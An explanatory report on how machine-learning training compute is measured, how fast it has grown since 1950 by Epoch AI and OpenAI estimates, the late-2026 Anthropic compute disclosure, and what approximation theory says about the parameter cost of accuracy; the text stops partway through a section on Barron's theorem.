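# The exponential growth of training compute in machine learning and the demand for accuracy behind it

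## How training compute and model accuracy are measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the calculation that sets them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that training compute for historically important models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

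A common explanation for the exponential growth of training compute is that people want more accurate models, which take more compute to train. This combines a technical claim, that the compute required rises steeply as the accuracy target gets stricter, with a historical claim, that the desire for accuracy led developers to spend more. The technical claim could be true even if the historical one is false. Compute might have grown because chips got cheaper or because investors supplied the money, with better accuracy as a welcome side effect. Testing either claim requires measures of both compute and accuracy.

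### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for decimal numbers. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Some papers instead use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

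By convention, training compute covers only the training of the finished model. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, recommends leaving out earlier trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them. A published figure for training compute is therefore lower than the total compute a developer used to develop the model.

There are two standard ways to estimate the figure. One counts operations from the design of the model. Most parameters in a neural network are weights: the computer multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for each token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model processes as one unit. This is the forward pass, which produces a prediction. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights, and it needs two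 calculations at each layer: how the error would change if the weights changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed, so that the correction can travel back to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the resulting rule:

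C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses a count of 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, to calculate a training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

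The 6ND rule omits some of the work in attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to others in the text. The omitted work depends on the length of the text and not on N. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, it was usually under 10 percent of the total, and the paper's calculation ignores it. Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for this work which, as a fraction of the 6ND estimate, is roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values the network carries for each token). For a model 10,000 values wide that attends in full to 100,000 tokens, the omitted work adds more than 80 percent to the estimate, so the rule can undercount badly when developers train on long texts.

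Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because they use only some of their parameters to process each token. The convention is to count only these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would have inflated the estimate about thirtyfold.

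The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the share of their advertised peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100 percent because processors wait for data from memory or other chips, and because programmers cannot divide every calculation evenly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Its worked example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's Image GPT model that took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, meaning the work that one V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the same utilization, a thousand V100s would need about 97 days to perform the 3.15 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3.

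Where Epoch AI could apply both methods to the same model, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It prefers counting operations because the other method depends on utilization, which is usually a guess. Undisclosed training details create more uncertainty than the choice of method. The database gives each entry a 90 percent interval, which extends by a factor of 3 either way when the developer has reported the details, 10 when some assumption is doubtful, and 31 when the estimate is speculative. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

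### Growth rates and doubling times

If compute multiplies by a constant factor g every year, then after t years it equals C₀ × gᵗ, where C₀ is the starting amount. The doubling time is the value of t at which gᵗ reaches 2:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Training compute that grows by a factor of 5 each year doubles every 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 months, or about 5.2 months. It doubles every 6 months exactly if the yearly factor is 4, and about every 3.6 months if the factor is 10.

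Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives log C = log C₀ + t × log g, which is the equation of a straight line in t. Charts of training compute therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope is the number of tenfold increases per year, which is 0.70 for growth of 5 times a year. Sevilla and colleagues fitted such lines to their data and reported both slopes and doubling times, for instance 0.6 tenfold increases a year and a doubling time of 5.7 months. A straight line on this kind of chart shows that the yearly growth ratio held steady, but it doesn't show why.

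When training compute grows fivefold each year, a threefold error in a compute estimate equals about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals a little over two years. An error of either size in one model's estimate hardly affects a trend that spans decades, but it can easily reverse the order of two models released in the same year.

### Loss, benchmarks and the capabilities index

The measure of accuracy depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In a later reinforcement learning stage, it receives a reward for correct answers or completed tasks. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built a small-scale version of this sequence in chess. Their models first learned to predict the moves of human games, then imitated worked examples, and then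 tried puzzles, earning a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Compute is counted slightly differently in the reinforcement learning stage, at about eight operations per parameter for each token, with two to generate the token and six to learn from it.

The measure of accuracy in pretraining is the loss. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if a model gave the correct next tokens at three places in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the three values would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, 1.46. A better model that gave those tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a loss of 1.11, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

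Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity". The weaker model's perplexity of 4.3 can be read as the number of equally likely options it is choosing among. Loss and perplexity are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) therefore converts the values to a per-character basis before comparing models from different developers.

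Benchmark error is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets wrong. It can move quite differently from the loss. For example, a model might give the right answer to a question a probability of 0.1 and some wrong answer a higher one. If training lifts the right answer to 0.4 while a wrong one sits at 0.5, the loss on that question falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but the model still gets it wrong on a test that counts only its top choice. A further rise to 0.55 cuts the loss by only 0.32, but the model now gets the question right. The two measures are still related. In the chess experiments, the pretraining loss predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text.

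Single benchmarks also stop distinguishing the leading models once those models answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one capability score. Epoch AI researchers introduced the technique in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the method borrows from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different tests. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, each model gets a capability, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 percent where capability equals difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

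The ECI fit uses only benchmark scores, so a researcher can plot ECI against training compute without having built a relationship between the two into the index. The compute estimates can still introduce circularity, because Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses almost nothing. Epoch AI tells users to exclude those entries from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute. This advice is important here because the most secretive developers also train some of the largest models.

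### Where error comes from

A model's total error has several sources, and different resources reduce them. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, set out a split that suits the subject well because it includes the cost of computation. It compares four predictors, each a little worse than the one before. Here they are with invented loss figures:

- The best possible predictor has a loss of 1.50. This is the irreducible loss, which remains because the data are partly unpredictable.
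- The best predictor within the chosen family, such as all networks of a certain size and design, has a loss of 1.60. The extra 0.10 is approximation error.
- The family member that best fits the training sample has a loss of 1.75 on new data. The extra 0.15 is estimation error, the price of learning from a finite sample.
- The predictor that training actually delivers has a loss of 1.80, because the calculation stopped before it found the best fit. The extra 0.05 is optimization error.

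The excess loss, 0.30 in this example, is the loss above the irreducible part and the most that a better model could remove. The percentage change in total loss can therefore be misleading. A cut from 1.80 to 1.70 lowers the total loss by under 6 percent but the excess loss by a third.

For text, the irreducible loss is the entropy of the language, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a reader who knew its true probabilities. Nobody can observe this entropy directly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* notes that any model's average loss is an upper bound on it, so better models can only lower the bound. Estimates of excess loss are therefore also uncertain.

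Statisticians also use the older terms bias and variance, which describe the predictions that result when the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a fresh random sample of data. Bias measures how far the average of these predictions is from the best possible prediction, and variance measures how much the individual predictions scatter around their average. Approximation error seems similar to bias, and estimation error seems similar to variance. Textbooks often treat each pair as synonyms, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) does so explicitly.

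*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) proves that bias and variance differ from approximation and estimation error. For a broad class of error measures that includes squared error and the loss of language models, approximation error is only one component of bias. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance, and optimization error is part of variance. The two pairs coincide in ordinary linear regression, which may be why people still confuse them.

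Bias can be smaller than approximation error because an average of models need not belong to the same family as the models themselves. For example, the simplest kind of decision tree predicts one value below a cut-off and another above it. The average of two such trees with different cut-offs has three levels, which no single tree of that kind can reproduce. This average may fit the target better than any member of the family. Brown and Ali showed this with deeper decision trees on an artificial problem. Past a depth of six, the measured bias had fallen to zero, although even the best available tree still missed the target. A measured bias of zero therefore does not prove that a model family is large enough.

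Each of the reducible errors responds to a different resource:

| Change | Error it reduces | Where the cost enters 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Approximation error | N rises |
| More training data | Estimation error | D rises |
| More training steps | Optimization error | D rises, since it counts every token processed, repeats included |

Data and steps share the letter D because training on new text takes the same amount of arithmetic as training on the same text again. Only new text adds information about the language. Bottou and Bousquet note that a larger family of functions typically has a higher estimation error when the amount of data stays fixed, so adding parameters tends to require more data. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by D.

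How a developer should divide the effort depends on whether data or computing time is the limit. If data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, training can continue until the optimization error is negligible, and the developer only has to balance approximation error against estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet showed that when computing time is the limit, it can be better to stop optimizing early and use the computation to process more examples.

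## The published record of training compute since 1950

### A doubling time of 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, is the best-known early estimate of how fast training compute was growing, and also the steepest. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. By its figures, compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have produced only a 7-fold increase over the same period. The first version of the post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months.

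Sevilla and colleagues count only 15 systems in Amodei and Hernandez's sample. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Their trend line therefore describes the top of the field rather than a typical model. They used both standard estimation methods, usually assuming one-third utilization for graphics processors (GPUs), and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

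For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is very close for such estimates. Other entries required more guesswork. For Google's 2016 translation system, the known training time was for a research version. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but passed over it once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez used the geometric mean of that range, about 32, as the multiplier.

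A 2019 addendum extended the record back to 1959, with estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten. Until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. The "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, barely affected the trend. Better hardware is roughly enough to explain growth at that pace, so evidence of any special role for the demand for accuracy has to come from after 2012.

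### A slower trend in a larger sample

Sevilla and colleagues assembled a sample eight times as large, with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system's paper had to have an explicit learning component, report experiments and advance the state of the art. The system also had to meet one criterion for notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers used their judgment to select those. They also dropped a few systems with unusually little compute for their date, often from novel domains such as poker.

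To get intervals for their trend lines, they refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. That range matches the gap they had found between different ways of estimating the same model's training compute.

| Period | Group | Systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) |
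| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) |

The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go system, in late 2015. Models in this group used ten to a hundred times more compute than expected from the regular trend.

The two datasets are consistent, even though one gives a doubling time of 5.7 months and the other 3.4. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. The difference comes from the later years. The same method gives 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022, and 5.7 for the two periods together.

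Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because there is a drop where the two fitted lines meet. The earlier line ends near 10²¹ FLOP, and the later one starts near 5 × 10¹⁹. The period OpenAI analyzed ended with a cluster of systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute, including the AlphaGo family, and a line fitted to a few years that end on a peak will be too steep for the long run.

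Sevilla and colleagues suggest that a single trend may have slowed after 2017, or that a separate trend of very large models may have split off in late 2015, in which case Amodei and Hernandez mixed the two together. They prefer the second explanation, partly because the single trend predicted the following years badly. They cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues also point to a sharp change in what large companies were willing to spend.

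The break around 2010 in the three-era division is well supported. Its exact date is debatable because the slope changes without a jump, but starting the modern era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

The evidence for a separate large-scale era is much weaker. The researchers chose the large-scale systems by eye, then found a cutoff that reproduced their choice, which was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of systems from around the same date. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 raises the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32 and lengthens their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate therefore doesn't depend much on the cutoff, but this doesn't show that two groups exist, since any cutoff would divide even a single group into an upper and a lower part. The researchers say they are not confident in the distinction.

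A single trend line fitted to all 98 systems since 2010 also gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, so the estimate of about six months holds whether or not there was a third era.

### Notable models and frontier models

Epoch AI has continued the series with a much larger database, which held over 3,000 models in September 2025 (*Data on AI Models*). For the main trend, Epoch AI fits the same kind of line to the 428 notable models published since 2010 that have both a date and a compute estimate. The headline growth rate is 4.4 times a year, while the regression table published with it gives 4.7, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The mismatch is harmless because the headline figure lies inside that interval and the two rates correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months.

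Publication date accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in log compute, but models released close together can still differ widely. Google DeepMind's earth-science model FGN, released in June 2025, was trained with 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. xAI's language model Grok 4, released 27 days later, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 52,000 times as much.

Fitting a narrower set of models gives a different slope. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted separate lines to several groups of models, using data up to May 2024. It counts a model as "top 10" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release.

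| Group | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Top 10, all kinds | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Top 10, all kinds, after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Top 10 language models, after the slowdown | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) |

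Epoch AI also tested whether a plain exponential fitted the data best. For notable models, no alternative was reliably better. For the top 10, a line with a bend around 2018 fitted better in every one of 1,000 resamples. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the bend is that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to the hardware developers already had, so they could grow quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. The growth rate after the bend is sensitive to which systems are included. The 4.2 in the table leaves out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, and including them lowers it to 3.3.

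Language models began with far less training compute than the largest game-playing and vision systems and caught up around mid-2020, near the release of GPT-3. Their growth of 9.5 times a year includes that catching up, so it would be a poor guide to the future. Training compute also grew about fivefold a year within individual companies (5 times at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 7 times at Meta), which suggests that the trend was not due only to richer companies entering the field.

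Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's summary of key findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 for the annual factor. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute at its release.

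The two headline rates, 4.4 and 5, differ because the notable-model line starts in 2010 and the frontier line in 2020, and because the notable-model line gives every entry equal weight. Its entries include models trained with little compute, which the frontier line excludes. These models keep qualifying as notable because a paper can set a benchmark record without a large compute budget. DeepMind's language model Mogrifier RLSTM, for example, entered the list in November 2022 with 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than AlexNet had used ten years before.

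The difference between the frontier and notable rates may not be real, since the interval around the frontier rate contains the entire interval around the notable rate. Over six years, growth of 4.4 times a year multiplies compute by about 7,300, and growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by about 15,600. These totals differ by about a factor of two, and many individual estimates in the database are uncertain by more than that.

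### From GPT-3 to Grok 4, and on to December 2026

Two well-placed models are enough for a rough check. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, 5.12 years later. The ratio is about 1,610, so

yearly growth = 1,610^(1 / 5.12) ≈ 4.2

This growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 5.8 months. It is lower than the headline estimate of fivefold growth per year but within that estimate's interval. If compute had grown fivefold every year from GPT-3, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4.

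A growth rate calculated from two points depends heavily on each of them. If the Grok 4 estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the annual growth factor could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.3. GPT-3 was also unusually large for its time, and starting instead from Meena, a Google chatbot of January 2020 with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, raises the factor to 4.7. The check supports growth of four to five times a year but is not precise enough to narrow that range.

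Epoch AI ran a similar test in 2024, projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra that December, it gave 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ against an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. The match is good but partly circular, because the data used to estimate the growth rates included both models. Epoch AI also reported that data from before GPT-3 would have supported growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates give between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a ninefold range, so a forecast made in 2020 would have got the direction right but the size only roughly.

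Extending the trend of fivefold annual growth seventeen months past Grok 4 multiplies compute by a little under ten, to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is Grok 4, at a tenth of that amount.

Higher figures exist, but they are guesses. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The analysis notes that this is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend would have predicted, but the match is weak evidence for the trend because the figure is a guess about one model rather than a measurement. Even if the figure is right, it is a fifth of the December figure.

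Growth may still have continued. The developers of the leading models of 2026 have mostly kept their training compute secret, and one of them could have trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP without announcing it. But after mid-2025, the fivefold line is an extrapolation that no public data point supports.

### Gaps and errors in the data

The database is missing models at both the low and high ends of training compute. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. Companies also say little about their most expensive models. Epoch AI's list of notable models runs to September 2025 but has no entry for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5, which all came out earlier that year. Only three models on the list exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The most recent part of the frontier trend therefore depends on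 models from two companies.

Missing models distort a growth rate only if the pattern of omission changes over time. Sevilla and colleagues made this argument about low-compute models. If the sample misses the same share of them every year, the trend line is too high but its slope is correct. If researchers find obscure recent papers more easily than obscure old ones, the slope shifts too. The pattern has clearly changed for high-compute models. OpenAI published GPT-3's compute to three digits, but the figure for GPT-4 is speculative. Secrecy about the highest-compute models would, by itself, make measured growth slower than actual growth.

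The top-five rule creates a different problem because it selects models by training compute, the same quantity whose trend the regression estimates. Suppose every major developer stopped scaling and trained new models with half the compute of the old ones. None of those models would make the top five, so they would add no points to the regression, and the fitted rate could stay near fivefold long after growth had stopped.

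Some entries also count the same compute more than once. The list gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each for Google's PaLM, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, and 2.7 × 10²⁴ for Minerva. Google made the last three by training PaLM a little further, so one large run supplies four data points. The regression treats them as independent, which makes its interval somewhat narrower than it should be.

Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because the model generates much of its own training data, and the choice of what to count can change the estimate greatly. Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implied about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies a similar figure. Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. The list gives no reason for the lower figure, but the figure probably leaves out the simulated games, which Epoch AI's 2024 analysis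 said used most of the compute in the two AlphaGo outliers.

With the lower figure, the famous 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero shrinks to about 1,400-fold. Growth in those years was still rapid. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to Google's 2016 translation system, which Epoch AI lists at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, though that estimate includes the guessed factor of 32. But the 2017 peak disappears, and with it the apparent stall that Lyzhov described. From the translation system to GPT-3, compute doubled about every eight months. This also weakens the evidence for a separate large-scale era, since Sevilla and colleagues had used the stall to argue for it.

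For recent language models, the list's totals appear to include training done after pretraining. The total is 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴, or 18 percent more, for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek made from V3 with reinforcement learning. When a company doesn't disclose the compute for either stage, an estimator has to guess both.

Numerical precision adds more ambiguity. OpenAI's 2018 rule ignored it, but chips can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same machines running for the same time can yield two different totals.

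Random errors in the estimates largely cancel across 428 models, but a shared bias would remain, and Epoch AI states that its regression assumes there is none. If the estimates for 2020 were right and those for 2025 were three times too high, measured growth of 5 times a year would correspond to true growth of 4 times a year. Until December 2026, outsiders had few ways to check for such a bias in the estimates for the most secretive companies.

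### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic provided a partial check on outside estimates of its training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released the company's record of pretraining loss. The same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. IT之家 reported these remarks in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

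The round number comes from regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for oversight when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish worried that the higher threshold misses capable models. The statement gives only an upper limit on training compute, so it does not distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁵.

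*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from McCandlish that Anthropic's figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

The disclosure barely changes the long-term trend among notable models. Epoch AI's list has 428 entries, of which four are Claude models, the latest from February 2025. Even if all four compute estimates were several times too high, correcting them would have little effect on the trend line.

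The frontier series is more vulnerable to estimation errors because it uses few models and assumes the estimates are unbiased, which those for Anthropic were not. Whether the same bias affects estimates for other companies is unknown. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If it does, estimates for OpenAI or Google could be more accurate than those for Anthropic were.

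The disclosure also shows that the frontier in training compute can differ from the frontier in capability. Epoch AI's compute series defines the frontier by training compute. On a line that rises fivefold a year and passes through Grok 4, the largest runs used 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2024. By December 2026, a model trained with less than that is at least fifty times below the line. Yet some Anthropic models that far below the line were among the most capable in the world when released. A developer could therefore lead in capability in 2026 with the compute of a 2024 frontier model, which McCandlish attributes largely to better algorithms. The growth rate of the largest runs reflects how much compute some developers chose to use, and it is a poor guide to how much the best available accuracy required.

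The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN discussion who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, points out that the statement is consistent with larger totals for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for Mythos therefore remains possible, although the company's statement that outsiders usually guess too high is some reason to doubt it.

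Nesov's revisions show how loosely the public evidence had constrained these numbers. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate and cut the guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. For Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, Nesov now guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from 6 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit arithmetic. The fivefold line will be at about 5.6 × 10²⁷ that month, before the run has finished.

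## What approximation theory says about the cost of accuracy

Approximation theory is the mathematics of how closely simple functions can match complicated ones. It can be used to study what accuracy requires without relying on how much compute developers chose to use. It assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so only approximation error remains. Its main results concern how many parameters a model needs to bring that error below a chosen target.

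### Universal approximation

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a well-known result: for any continuous function on the unit cube and any tolerance above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the cube. Each unit in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed S-shaped function called a sigmoid. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

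The S-shape turned out to matter little. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved the same result for any continuous, bounded, non-constant activation function (the function each unit applies). The popular ReLU activation, which outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, is unbounded, but the difference between two shifted ReLUs is bounded, and Hornik noted that the argument extends to such cases.

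Both theorems allow as many units as necessary, and neither gives a number, so they hold whether accuracy requires few units or many. Cybenko proved his theorem by contradiction. He assumed that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and showed that this is impossible, without constructing a network whose units could be counted. He suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

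### The classical rate

A simple way to get a price is to cut the space of inputs into small cells and fit a separate formula in each, a calculation that *Precision Machine Learning* sets out. Suppose the target function has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the cells have sides of length h. There are then h^(−d) cells, and each needs a fixed number of parameters. If the function has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell will miss it by at most about h^s. Calling this error e and eliminating h gives

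N ∝ e^(−d/s)

where N is the number of parameters. Halving the error multiplies N by 2^(d/s):

| Derivatives | d = 2 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 4 | About 1 million | About 10³⁰ |
| s = 2 | 2 | 1,024 | About 10¹⁵ |
| s = 4 | 1.4 | 32 | About 34 million |

For a function with two derivatives, halving the error takes twice as many parameters if the function has 2 inputs, and about 1,000 times as many if it has 20. This steep rise with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness offsets it, because a function that changes gently can be approximated accurately with larger cells.

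Neural networks don't have to use a grid, but *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) shows that they can at least match one. ReLU layers can fold the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself repeatedly, producing sawtooth waves with more teeth each time. Subtracting m of these waves from x, scaled so that each is a quarter of the height of the one before, gives x² to within 2^(−2m−2). Products follow from squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and polynomials follow from products. A deep network can therefore approximate the polynomials in all the grid's cells, using on the order of e^(−d/s) weights times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/e.

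The rate assumes that the error is the largest gap between the network and the function anywhere in the cube, that the function and its derivatives up to order s have a fixed bound, and that a single network design must work for every such function once its weights are adjusted. It therefore describes the hardest functions in the class. An easy function can need far fewer weights. For x², each extra sawtooth cuts the error to a quarter, so halving the error adds a few weights instead of multiplying their number.

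Yarotsky derived a lower bound from *Optimal nonlinear approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989), which implies that a network needs at least a constant times e^(−d/s) weights if the weights depend continuously on the target function, meaning that a tiny change in the target never makes them jump. The best weights do jump in general, even for shallow networks. Without the continuity condition, Yarotsky's general lower bound is only e^(−d/(2s)). With two derivatives and 20 inputs, halving the error then raises the minimum number of weights 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold.

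Some networks beat the classical rate. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes a later result of Yarotsky's for functions with a bounded slope, the s = 1 case. The error falls as N^(−2/d) instead of N^(−1/d), so at d = 20 halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many weights instead of about a million times as many. But the depth of these networks grows in proportion to the number of weights, while networks used in practice are far shallower for their size. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. If depth grows only as a power of log(1/e), Yarotsky's lower bound on the number of weights is again e^(−d/s), apart from logarithmic factors, even without the assumption that the weights depend continuously on the function being approximated. The classical rate is therefore a fair guide to the worst case for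 networks of realistic depth.

### Barron's theorem

The worst case may be too pessimistic for the functions people want to learn. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a class of functions for which the number of inputs drops out of the rate. Any function in the class is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Multiplying the size of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results gives a number C_f, which measures how much the function oscillates. The restriction is that C_f must be finite. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, a network with one hidden layer of n sigmoid units can then achieve

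mean squared error ≤ (2 r C_f)² / n

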